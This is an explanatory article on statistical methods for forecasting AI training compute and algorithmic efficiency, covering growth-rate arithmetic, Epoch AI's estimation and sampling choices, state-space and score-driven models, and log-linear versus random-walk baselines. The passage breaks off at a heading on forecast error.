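# Time-series methods for forecasting training compute and algorithmic efficiency in AI

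## What is being forecast, and what a time-series model adds

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, a large set of numbers, over many passes through example data. Each adjustment requires additions and multiplications. The total number of these operations is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The training compute of the largest models has grown roughly exponentially for more than a decade. Over the same period, researchers have found ways to reach a given level of performance with less compute, and that saving has also grown roughly exponentially.

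Many forecasts of AI progress extend these two trends into the future. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) called trend extrapolation the most widely used statistical forecasting technique, and counted extrapolations of compute and of efficiency among the most significant AI forecasts outside expert surveys. The simplest way to extrapolate is to draw a straight line through the past data points and extend it. A time-series model describes statistically how a quantity changes from one date to the next. It also specifies how far the points scatter around the trend and whether the trend itself can change, both of which affect the forecast's margin of error.

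### Compute, efficiency and their product

Analysts can estimate training compute by counting operations or from the hardware used and how long it ran. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* did both for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. The first method multiplies 1.2 million images by 90 passes over them, 0.75 billion add-multiplies per image, two operations per add-multiply, and a factor of three to cover the forward and backward passes of training, which gives a little under 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. The second gives almost the same answer, based on two graphics chips running for five to six days at an assumed third of their rated speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps the main public data on AI models, puts xAI's language model Grok 4 at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a billion times as much.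 Such figures normally cover only the final training run, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used for earlier experiments.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Algorithmic progress is the growth of that efficiency. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, fixed the level at AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 a newer network, EfficientNet-b0, reached that score with 44 times less compute than AlexNet, using 22 times fewer passes over the images and half the operations per pass.

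The measured efficiency gain depends on the performance threshold chosen. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and Hernandez and Brown note that stopping there would have cut the gain from 44 to 30. The gain can also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function f(C), where a new algorithm needs compute C/f(C) to match the performance an old one reaches with compute C. When f rises with C, measured efficiency increases as developers train larger models, even if nobody invents a better algorithm. Forecasts that treat efficiency as a series independent of compute may therefore be misleading.

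Effective compute combines the two quantities. It is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year:

$$E_t = C_t \times \frac{A_t}{A_0}$$

Here C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and year 0 is the base year. In the standard example, from Hernandez and Brown, the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 and the efficiency of training to AlexNet's level of performance rose 25-fold, so effective compute rose 7.5 million-fold. They call this calculation more speculative than the rest of their paper, with reason, because it applies an efficiency gain measured on image classification to systems that play Go. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that effective compute is harder to measure than training compute, and that it has no meaning until someone chooses which performance measure to hold fixed.

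### Growth-rate arithmetic

Both series span many powers of ten and grow by multiplication, so analysts model their logarithms. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year then follows a straight line. Logarithms also make proportional errors comparable across models. OpenAI aimed for compute estimates correct within a factor of two to three, and on a logarithmic scale that error is as wide for AlexNet as for a model a billion times larger.

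Sources quote growth in three interchangeable forms. If a quantity multiplies by F each year, its growth rate in base-10 logarithms (orders of magnitude a year) is g, and its doubling time in months is T:

$$g = \log_{10} F, \qquad T = \frac{12 \times \log_{10} 2}{g} \approx \frac{3.61}{g}$$

Growth of 4.2 times a year gives g = 0.62 and a doubling about every 5.8 months. This is an increase of 320% a year, not 420%. Some papers use natural logarithms, which give 1.44 for the same growth rate.

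Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the logarithmic growth rates of the two add. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.70 a year in base-10 logarithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that algorithmic progress doubled effective compute every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or 0.43 a year. Together the rates come to 1.13, which means effective compute would grow about thirteenfold a year and double every 3.2 months. The two estimates cover different periods, so the total illustrates the method rather than measuring actual growth.

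Small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in compute after a few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that fivefold yearly growth until 2030 would allow training runs with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today's. Epoch AI's estimate of the growth rate has a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year. Over five years, fourfold yearly growth would multiply compute by about 1,000, and sixfold growth by about 7,800. Both figures assume that the rate stays constant for all five years.

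### Where the estimates come from

The history of these estimates gives some reason to doubt that supposition. OpenAI's 2018 analysis compared well-known models from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, and found the 300,000-fold increase already mentioned. It first reported a doubling time of 3.5 months, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* still quotes, and later gave 3.4. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, but warned that past trends could not show how long it would last. Later models did not keep up that pace. An addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012, so even the first well-known study of the series found a break in the trend.

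The 2020 efficiency study estimated a doubling time for algorithmic efficiency, as the 2018 study had for compute. It found a 44-fold saving in compute over seven years, which it estimated as a doubling every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that they had few data points. On machine translation they found a 61-fold saving in three years, and they left open how far any of these rates would apply to other tasks.

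The 2018 study used about 15 models. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) used more than 120 and found a doubling time closer to six months. It also proposed a separate group of very large corporate models, beginning around 2015 or 2016, that started from a much higher level and grew more slowly. By September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* covered more than 3,000 models. To measure algorithmic efficiency, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) and got a doubling time of about nine months. They argued that the 2020 method understates progress when it holds performance at a level as low as AlexNet's. Ho and colleagues then applied the statistical approach to about 231 language models and got a 95% interval for the doubling time of around 5 to 14 months.

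| Estimate | What it covers | Doubling time (months) | Yearly factor | Growth rate (log<sub>10</sub> per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | | | | |
| OpenAI, addendum | 1959–2012 | about 24 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4 | 11.5 | 1.06 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Deep-learning models, from 2010–2012 | 6 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Large-scale models, from 2015–2016 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.36 |
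| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models, since 2020 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.70 |
| **Algorithmic efficiency** | | | | |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classification, 2012–2019 | 16 | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification | 9 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 0.43 |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of models and methods, and part may be real change in how fast the quantities grew. Neither the table nor a single fitted line is enough to separate the two.

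### Level, growth rate and noise

A time-series model has to specify the level, the growth rate and the noise. Write y<sub>t</sub> for the logarithm of, say, the largest training compute on record at the end of year t. The level μ<sub>t</sub> is the true value of that logarithm, the growth rate β<sub>t</sub> is its expected change over the next year, and ε<sub>t</sub> is measurement noise, an error in one observation that does not carry over to the next:

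$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \beta_t$$

Measurements in this field are noisy. In its 2018 analysis, OpenAI estimated that training AlexNet took 5.4 to 5.8 teraflop/s-days (one is a trillion operations per second for a day). In its 2020 study, it estimated 3.1 using a re-implementation of the same network. The estimates differ by about a quarter of an order of magnitude.

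The other kind of randomness is process noise, a change in the true level or growth rate that persists. Suppose this year's figure is 0.3 above the forecast, a factor of two. If the surprise is measurement noise, the forecast for three years ahead should not change. If the level has jumped, that forecast rises by the same factor of two. If growth has sped up by 0.3 a year and stays at the faster rate, the forecast rises by 0.3 for the past year and 0.9 for the next three, a total of 1.2, or a factor of 16. A single data point is consistent with all three explanations, and time-series methods differ largely in how they divide the surprise among them.

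With a fixed trend the growth rate never changes, and every departure from the line is noise:

$$y_t = \mu_0 + \beta t + \varepsilon_t$$

Ho and colleagues assume in their main model that algorithmic progress is exponential at a constant rate. They also tried versions in which the exponents of the scaling law could differ or change over time, and these predicted held-out data almost as well. The good fit of the constant-rate version is therefore only weak evidence that the rate was constant.

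A drifting trend lets the growth rate take a small random step ζ<sub>t</sub> each year, and the steps accumulate:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \zeta_t$$

In a broken trend the rate holds still, changes abruptly at some date τ, and then holds still again:

$$\beta_t = \begin{cases} \beta_{\text{old}} & t < \tau \\ \beta_{\text{new}} & t \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

A break can also strike the level, as a single jump with the same slope on either side.

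An invented series shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of trend model. The series' base-10 logarithm rises by 0.7 a year for three years and then by 0.4 a year for two. A least-squares line through the six points has a slope of 0.59, which implies growth by a factor of about 58 over the next three years. A model with a break after the third year continues the 0.4 slope, which implies a factor of about 16. A drifting trend will usually give a factor between the two, and closer to 16 the more freely its slope can change.

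### Parameter-driven and observation-driven models

Once the growth rate can change, the model needs a rule for how it changes. In 1981 the statistician David Cox sorted such rules into two classes, parameter-driven and observation-driven. *Predicting Time-Varying Parameters with Parameter-Driven and Observation-Driven Models* (Koopman, Lucas and Scharth, 2012) explains how they differ.

In a parameter-driven model, the changing parameter has its own random shocks, as in the drifting trend above. Nobody observes ζ<sub>t</sub>, so even someone who knows every past data point and every constant in the model can give only a probable range for the current growth rate. The main parameter-driven models are state-space models, in which unobserved quantities evolve with their own shocks and the analyst infers them from noisy data.

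An observation-driven model has no such hidden shock. A fixed formula computes next year's growth rate from this year's rate and the data seen so far:

$$\beta_{t+1} = h(\beta_t, y_t, y_{t-1}, \dots)$$

The rate still changes unpredictably over the long run because the formula's inputs are unpredictable. But once this year's observation is known, the model's rate for next year is fixed.

The two kinds of model differ in practice when an analyst estimates their constants, usually by maximising the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the data as a function of those constants. An observation-driven model gives the probability of each observation given the earlier ones, and the likelihood is the product of these probabilities. In a parameter-driven model, the analyst must average over every path the hidden parameter might have taken, which generally requires heavy simulation.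 However, *Score-driven time series models* (Harvey, 2021) explains that when the model is linear and all the noise is normally distributed, a recursive procedure called the Kalman filter computes the likelihood exactly. A plain drifting trend in log compute meets these conditions, so for this subject the amount of computation is a reason to prefer an observation-driven model mainly when the noise is not normal, for instance when a few estimates are wildly off.

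Koopman and colleagues point out that observation-driven models long had a weakness, which was that researchers had to devise the formula h for each new kind of data. Score-driven models provide a general method, moving the parameter in proportion to the score, which is the derivative of the log-likelihood of the newest observation with respect to that parameter. Nobody appears to have published a score-driven fit to training compute or algorithmic efficiency, where regressions, with or without a break, remain the usual tool.

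The two classes can also give the same update. *Tweedie's Formula and Score-Driven Updating* (Hansen and Tong, 2026) shows that in some special cases, including the Kalman filter, the score-driven step exactly matches the Bayesian update of a hidden parameter. A forecaster can also use a score-driven model without believing that growth in compute literally follows a formula in past data. In *Modelling time-varying interactions in complex systems*, Campajola, Di Gangi and colleagues (2021) see little reason to think that real systems follow score-driven dynamics, and use the method as a filter for a parameter whose true behaviour is unknown. In their simulations, it recovered a parameter that jumped abruptly between values.

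Koopman and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost by using the more convenient score-driven models. They simulated data from nine parameter-driven models and forecast them with score-driven ones. The mean squared error was usually less than 1% higher than the correct model's, and never more than 2.5% higher. The simulated data included counts, durations and financial volatility, in samples of up to 2,000 observations, whereas a year-end record of training compute from 2020 to 2025 has only six.

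## Preparing the two data series

A time-series model usually needs one number per date, at equal intervals, but neither series comes in that form. The compute data consist of several hundred estimates of very uneven quality, for models released at irregular intervals. There is hardly any direct data on efficiency, so analysts have to infer it from models' performance and training compute. Analysts therefore have to make several choices before fitting a statistical model, and these can change the estimated growth rate as much as the choice of statistical model can.

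### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

Some developers publish their training compute, and Epoch AI then records the figure. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, it estimates the rest mainly by the two methods that OpenAI used for AlexNet, and prefers to count operations. For language models built on the transformer, the network design that most of them share, the count comes down to a short formula:

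$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training, including repeats. Each token costs about two operations per parameter in the forward pass. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more per parameter.

The hardware method depends on utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days for ImageGPT, an image generator from 2020. At 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed 30% utilisation, that gives 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Utilisation in large training runs is typically 30% to 50%, but developers seldom report it. Epoch AI's *Records* lists it for only 63 of 3,731 models, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

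The two methods can agree closely. For Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta documented unusually well, the hardware method gives 7.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and the formula gives 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The gap of 0.04 on a base-10 logarithmic scale is negligible next to a year's growth.

Neither method works for many of the leading closed models, because their developers disclose too little. For these models, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of model performance. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. When Epoch AI tested this by leaving each known model out of the fit in turn, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of the worst estimates was for DeepSeek-v2, at 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP against a true value of 1.0 ×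 10<sup>24</sup>.

Each record also has a confidence grade, which Epoch AI defines as a 90% interval around the estimate:

| Grade | Error factor, up or down | Error in log<sub>10</sub> | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | about 0.5 | The developer reports the details, or the estimate needs only minor assumptions |
| Likely | 10 | 1.0 | Something important is ambiguous, such as the number format the chips used |
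| Speculative | 31 | about 1.5 | Training time and hardware are largely guesswork, as for GPT-4 |

The lowest grade spans a factor of 31 in each direction, a nearly thousandfold range that equals more than four years of growth at five times a year. Each grade describes the most uncertain of three quantities (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a well-documented compute figure can carry a poor grade because the dataset size is unknown. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that the grades have been defined as 90% intervals only since June 2024. These limits matter when converting the grades into variances.

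Epoch AI's pages sometimes give different compute estimates for the same model. Its list of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, while its table of notable models gives 2.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, more than three times as much. For xAI's Grok 3, the list gives 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the table gives 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A forecaster should take all values from one table and note its date.

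### Which models to include

The widest sample in common use is Epoch AI's set of "notable models". Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the log compute of 428 of them since 2010 and found growth of 4.7 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2, although the summary on the same page gives 4.4. Release dates account for 60% of the variance in log compute. Much of the rest is real variation in size, not error. For example, PeptideBERT, a small biology model, and Jais, an Arabic language model, came out one day apart in August 2023, but their compute differs by a factor of a million.

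A sample this wide is of little use for studying the largest training runs, and its selection rules may distort the trend. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* counts a model as notable if it has over 5,000 citations, a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance or historical significance. A model also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. The cost rule therefore selects models on something close to training compute, the quantity under study. The citation rule favors older models, because a cheap model from 2014 has had more time to collect 5,000 citations than one from 2025. Both rules thin out the small recent models, which would make growth look faster than it was, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

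Restricting the sample to frontier models removes most of the small ones. In its analysis of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, and found that their compute had grown 5.3 times a year since 2010. Moving the cut-off anywhere from the top five to the top twenty hardly changes this rate, which stays between 5.15 and 5.44. Changing the kind of definition matters much more. An earlier one, which selected models far enough above the average for a two-year window, gives only 3.7 times a year on the same data.

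Epoch AI has also changed what "frontier" means on its website, from the top ten in July 2026 to the top five by October. Rebuilding the list from the compute column is safer than relying on the label.

Neighbouring points in a top-ten sample are often not independent. Epoch AI counts a base model's compute towards any model built on it, so Google's PaLM and three of its descendants (U-PaLM, Flan-PaLM and Minerva) all appear in 2022 with between 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Nearly all of that compute comes from the same training run, so if the PaLM estimate is wrong, all four are wrong in the same direction. A regression that treats them as independent will give too narrow an interval.

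Compute estimates can also depend on each other even when the models are independent. Epoch AI based its estimate of the resources used to train Grok 4 on what it knew about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. For Inflection-2.5, a chatbot model from the start-up Inflection AI, Epoch AI started from the company's statement that the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is itself an estimate. Epoch AI then raised the result to match the compute reported for the previous Inflection model.

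The narrowest choice is the single record, the largest training run known at each date. This series is simple, has exactly one value for any date, and measures what most forecasts try to predict, the size of the largest run. But it discards nearly all the data. Only ten models have set the record since the start of 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 held it for more than 14 months, until AI21 Labs published Jurassic-1-Jumbo in August 2021. Jurassic-1-Jumbo held it for 23 days.

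The record is also more likely to be too high than too low, because it is the largest of many noisy estimates and a large upward error can make an estimate the largest. Such an error then stays in the series until a larger estimate replaces it. Standard time-series models assume that measurement noise does not persist in this way.

### The example series

The example series is the record at the end of each year from 2020 to 2025, in base-10 logarithms. All values come from Epoch AI's table of notable models. The last column shows the mid-year record for comparison.

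| Year | Record holder on 31 December | Training compute (FLOP) | Example series (log<sub>10</sub>) | Change over the year | Record on 30 June (log<sub>10</sub>) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 23.5 | | 23.5 |
| 2021 | FLAN 137B (Google) | 2.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 24.3 | 0.8 | 23.5 |
| 2022 | Minerva 540B (Google) | 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 24.4 | 0.1 | 24.4 |
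| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 25.7 | 1.3 | 25.3 |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 25.7 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 26.7 | 1.0 | 26.5 |

The table of notable models ends in September 2025, but in July 2026 Epoch AI still considered Grok 4 the largest known training run, so the value for 2025 does not change.

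The yearly changes look erratic, partly because of the choice of measurement date. Google DeepMind announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra on 6 December 2023. If it had waited a month, the record at the end of 2023 would have been GPT-4 Turbo's 25.3, and the jump of 1.3 would have split into 0.9 and 0.4. Measured at mid-year, the changes are 0.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, so the flat year is the one to June 2021, and 2024 shows moderate growth. Both versions describe the same ten record-setting models. If a method finds a slowdown in 2024 from the year-end values alone, that slowdown is probably a result of the measurement date.

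The value for 2021 is the least reliable. FLAN is a fine-tuned version of the pre-trained model behind LaMDA, Google's dialogue system, and both have 137 billion parameters. Yet the table lists LaMDA at 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than a fifth of FLAN's figure, which suggests that at least one estimate is wrong. Without FLAN, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan would hold the 2021 record at 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the value would be 24.0. The example series keeps 24.3 to match Epoch AI's data, but an error of 0.3 is quite possible.

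The values for 2023 and 2024 both come from Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so they contain the same error. Epoch AI calls its estimate for this model low-precision and bases it partly on hardware details and partly on benchmark scores. The lack of growth between the two years may also reflect missing data. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in 2024, probably exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but has no estimate for it.

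The series leaves out DeepMind's Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI excluded them from its preferred fit because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, and because they distorted the trend. Frontier growth after 2018 was 3.3 times a year with them and 4.2 without them. The exclusion no longer matters, because the current table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, and at that value neither system comes near a record from 2020 onwards. OpenAI's 2018 comparison, in which the largest run used 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, implies about 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A revision of more than two orders of magnitude to one of the best-known data points suggests that other estimates could also be far off.

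### How thin the recent data are

Compute estimates become scarcer towards the present, the part of the series that matters most for a forecast. Epoch AI has a compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models it tracks, or 38%. It has no estimate for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 or for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it believes all four exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. There appears to be no published estimate for any closed frontier model released in 2026.

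These gaps are systematic, since the companies that train the largest models often disclose the least. The known record is therefore better treated as a rough lower bound on the true one. If disclosure keeps falling, the measured record will flatten even if training runs keep growing, and no time-series method can distinguish this from a real slowdown using the compute data alone.

The size of the largest run may also be becoming less informative. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor. The company had focused on post-training, the further training that follows the main run, and had applied it to a smaller model. A series of one company's flagship models can show such a drop, while a series that tracks the largest run to date would stay flat. But company series are hard to use instead,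 because their trends can be very uncertain. When Epoch AI fitted a trend to OpenAI's five flagship GPT models up to 2024, it estimated that training compute grew 10.9 times a year, with a 90% interval from 4.0 to 62.6.

### Inferring algorithmic efficiency

Training compute has a true value for each model, even when outsiders do not know it. Algorithmic efficiency is a comparison between models, and somebody has to decide what to compare. Ho and colleagues (2024) did this with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's loss (its error in predicting text) from its parameters N and its training data D. They added terms for the year. In simplified form, with t the number of years since a base year:

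$$L = E + \frac{A}{\left(N e^{g_N t}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{g_D t}\right)^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. The year terms make a newer model behave as if it had more parameters and more data than it does. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the compute needed for a fixed loss falls at a rate of g<sub>N</sub> + g<sub>D</sub> a year in natural logarithms. The central estimate, a halving every 8.4 months, corresponds to a combined rate of 0.99. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months means that efficiency grew by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year, a wide range for a rate that a forecaster may want to extrapolate over several years.

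This method estimates a single growth rate for 2012 to 2023, so the implied efficiency plotted over time is a straight line by construction. A state-space model fitted to that line would only reproduce the assumption of steady growth. To get a real series, an analyst would have to let the rate vary from year to year, but with about 230 models over eleven years, each yearly estimate would rest on only some 20 models.

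Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) took a different route in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. No single benchmark stays useful for long, because models soon reach the top of the scale. The paper therefore places models and benchmarks on one common scale. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

$$p_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (c_m - d_b)}}$$

where c<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, d<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and a<sub>b</sub> describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Two models that never took the same test can still be comparable, provided that other models link their tests. Once every model has a capability value, an analyst can ask how much less compute newer models need to reach the same value. The resulting estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

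This approach covers recent models and includes gains from post-training, which a scaling law for text prediction largely misses. Its weak point is the compute data, because Epoch AI inferred the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o from their benchmark scores. Using those figures to study how scores depend on compute would be circular, and Epoch AI advises analysts to exclude them. Doing so removes some of the most capable models from an already small sample.

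Epoch AI faced the same difficulty when estimating compute. It did not infer the compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro from benchmarks, because the model came out later than the ones it would have used for comparison. Algorithms had improved in the meantime, so the model's scores would have suggested more compute than Google DeepMind had used. Estimating either compute or efficiency from performance therefore requires knowing the other.

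A slightly different question can give much higher rates. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, he took the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median slope across levels showed the compute needed falling 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave 60-fold. These rates correspond to halving times of about three and two months.

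The main objection is that the result depends heavily on a few compute-heavy models. The first model to reach a new level is often a very large one whose developer was not trying to save compute. Suppose it used three times as much compute as the methods of the day required, and an efficient small model matches it a year later. The line between them then includes a threefold saving that did not come from better algorithms. With only two or three years of data, such a starting point can strongly affect the estimated trend. Catch-up also differs from progress at the frontier, because a developer who follows can learn from the leader's methods and train on the leader's outputs. The estimate may indicate how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls, but it is a poor multiplier for the compute of the largest runs.

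### Why compute and time are hard to separate

All these methods have to split the improvement of AI models into a part due to more compute and a part due to better algorithms. Because developers used more compute every year, the two explanations make similar predictions. Suppose that performance P depends on log compute and on time, and that log compute itself grows at a steady rate g apart from deviations u:

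$$P = a \log_{10} C + b\,t, \qquad \log_{10} C = g\,t + u$$

Growth in efficiency is b/a, the yearly gain from better algorithms expressed in orders of magnitude of compute. If every model sat exactly on the compute trend, u would be zero, and the data would reveal only the total yearly improvement s = ag + b. Efficiency growth would then be

$$\frac{b}{a} = \frac{s}{a} - g$$

and it would depend entirely on what the analyst assumed about a, the value of extra compute.

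A small error in a has a large effect on the estimate of efficiency growth. If g = 0.70, s = 1.13 and a = 1, efficiency grew by 0.43 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 2.7. With the same g and s, the estimate rises to 0.71 (a factor of 5.2) if a is 0.8 and falls to 0.24 (a factor of 1.7) if a is 1.2. These numbers are illustrative, but their spread is close to the published 95% interval.

An analyst can separate the effects of compute and date only by using models with large deviations u, meaning models that used much more or much less compute than was usual at the time. The two series therefore need different samples. Record-setting models or the top ten by compute suit the compute trend, but in those samples compute and date move closely together. To estimate efficiency, an analyst needs small recent models and large old ones, and large old ones are by definition rare.

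### Scale and the choice of reference model

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives reasons to doubt the assumption made so far that there is one efficiency gain to measure. Gundlach and colleagues took the earlier estimate that algorithms had improved efficiency about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023 and tried to trace the gain to particular inventions. In small-scale experiments, they removed important innovations from a model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. From the literature, they estimated that the remaining ones added less than another 10-fold, for a total gain of less than 100-fold.

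Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The paper compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that dominated language modelling before 2017, at several sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage was modest for small models and grew for larger ones. Extrapolating this effect to the scale of modern training runs accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. The exact figure deserves less weight than the finding that the advantage grows with scale, because it relies on extrapolating well beyond the sizes trained.

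A simplified calculation shows what this does to a time series. Let the reducible part of the loss, the part that more compute can remove, fall as C<sup>−p</sup> for the old design and C<sup>−q</sup> for the new one, with q larger than p. The saving f(C), as defined earlier, then grows with scale:

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - p/q}$$

If p/q is a hypothetical 0.85 and C grows fivefold a year, measured efficiency rises by 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.105 orders of magnitude a year, or about 27%, even if no one invents anything new. If the reference model is also a transformer with the same exponent, the saving is constant and this growth disappears. The same history can therefore show rapid progress or almost none, depending on the reference model.

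Unlike compute, efficiency therefore has a separate series for each combination of performance measure, reference model and scale, and a forecaster has to choose one and keep to it. A common mistake would be to join a 2012–2023 estimate from text prediction to a 2023–2025 estimate from benchmarks and read the higher rate in the second part as an acceleration. If the scale of comparison rises with the frontier, the efficiency series already includes some of the growth in compute, and multiplying it by the compute series will count that growth twice.

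The errors in the two series are also linked. For a given level of performance, an estimate of compute that is 0.3 too high makes the model look 0.3 less efficient. These errors partly cancel when the two series are multiplied to get effective compute, so a forecasting model that treats them as independent will overstate its uncertainty.

### A directly measured record

Algorithmic efficiency can be measured almost directly in one small part of the field, the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, participants compete to train a small language model in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each run must reach a fixed loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text. The contest began with a training script that took 45 minutes, and by 2025 the record was below three minutes, a gain of at least 15-fold. Every improvement is dated,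 and anyone with the same chips can check a claim because the target and hardware are fixed and the code is public.

This series is much better for testing methods than anything available at the frontier. It has dozens of observations with small measurement errors, and an analyst can look for breaks in it without first checking whether the data are real. However, it measures something slightly different from algorithmic efficiency, because the contest counts time on fixed hardware. Times also fall when code keeps the chips busier or uses number formats that they process faster, even if the number of operations stays the same.

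The model is also tiny by current standards, about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019. Participants tune everything to one target, and some of their techniques may not help elsewhere. Given what Gundlach and colleagues found about scale, a 15-fold gain at this size is weak evidence about the gain for a model that uses a hundred million times more compute.

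## Fitting the baselines: a straight line and a random walk with drift

The two simplest forecasting models both assume a constant growth rate. Even with the same rate, they can give very different ranges for the largest training run three years from now, because they make opposite assumptions about whether a deviation from expected growth has a lasting effect.

### Two models of steady growth

The log-linear regression is the fixed trend from the first section, a straight line through the logarithms:

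$$y_t = a + \beta t + \varepsilon_t$$

Ordinary least squares picks the intercept a and the slope β that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances (residuals) between the points and the line. The usual formulas for the margin of error also assume that the errors ε are independent, so a record far above the line this year doesn't help predict where the record will stand relative to the line next year.

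The random walk with drift describes the change from one year to the next:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here μ without a subscript is the drift, or average yearly step. It is a growth rate, like β, and should not be confused with the level μ<sub>t</sub> of the first section. The shock n<sub>t</sub> averages zero and has standard deviation K. Adding up the steps from year 0 gives

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + \sum_{i=1}^{t} n_i$$

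This matches the regression equation except for the last term. In the regression, the value for year t includes only that year's error, while in the random walk it includes every shock through year t. The regression therefore treats all scatter as measurement noise, and the random walk treats it all as process noise in the level.

The estimated drift is the mean of the last m steps. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves only the two ends of the series:

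$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=t-m+1}^{t} (y_i - y_{i-1}) = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

The regression uses every point, though those near the ends count most. Its forecast continues the fitted line, even if the latest value lies well off it, whereas a random-walk forecast starts from the latest value. Epoch AI used the random-walk rule in 2024 when it started from GPT-3's compute and applied growth of four to five times a year to see how close the forecast would come to the compute of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

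### How the forecast error grows

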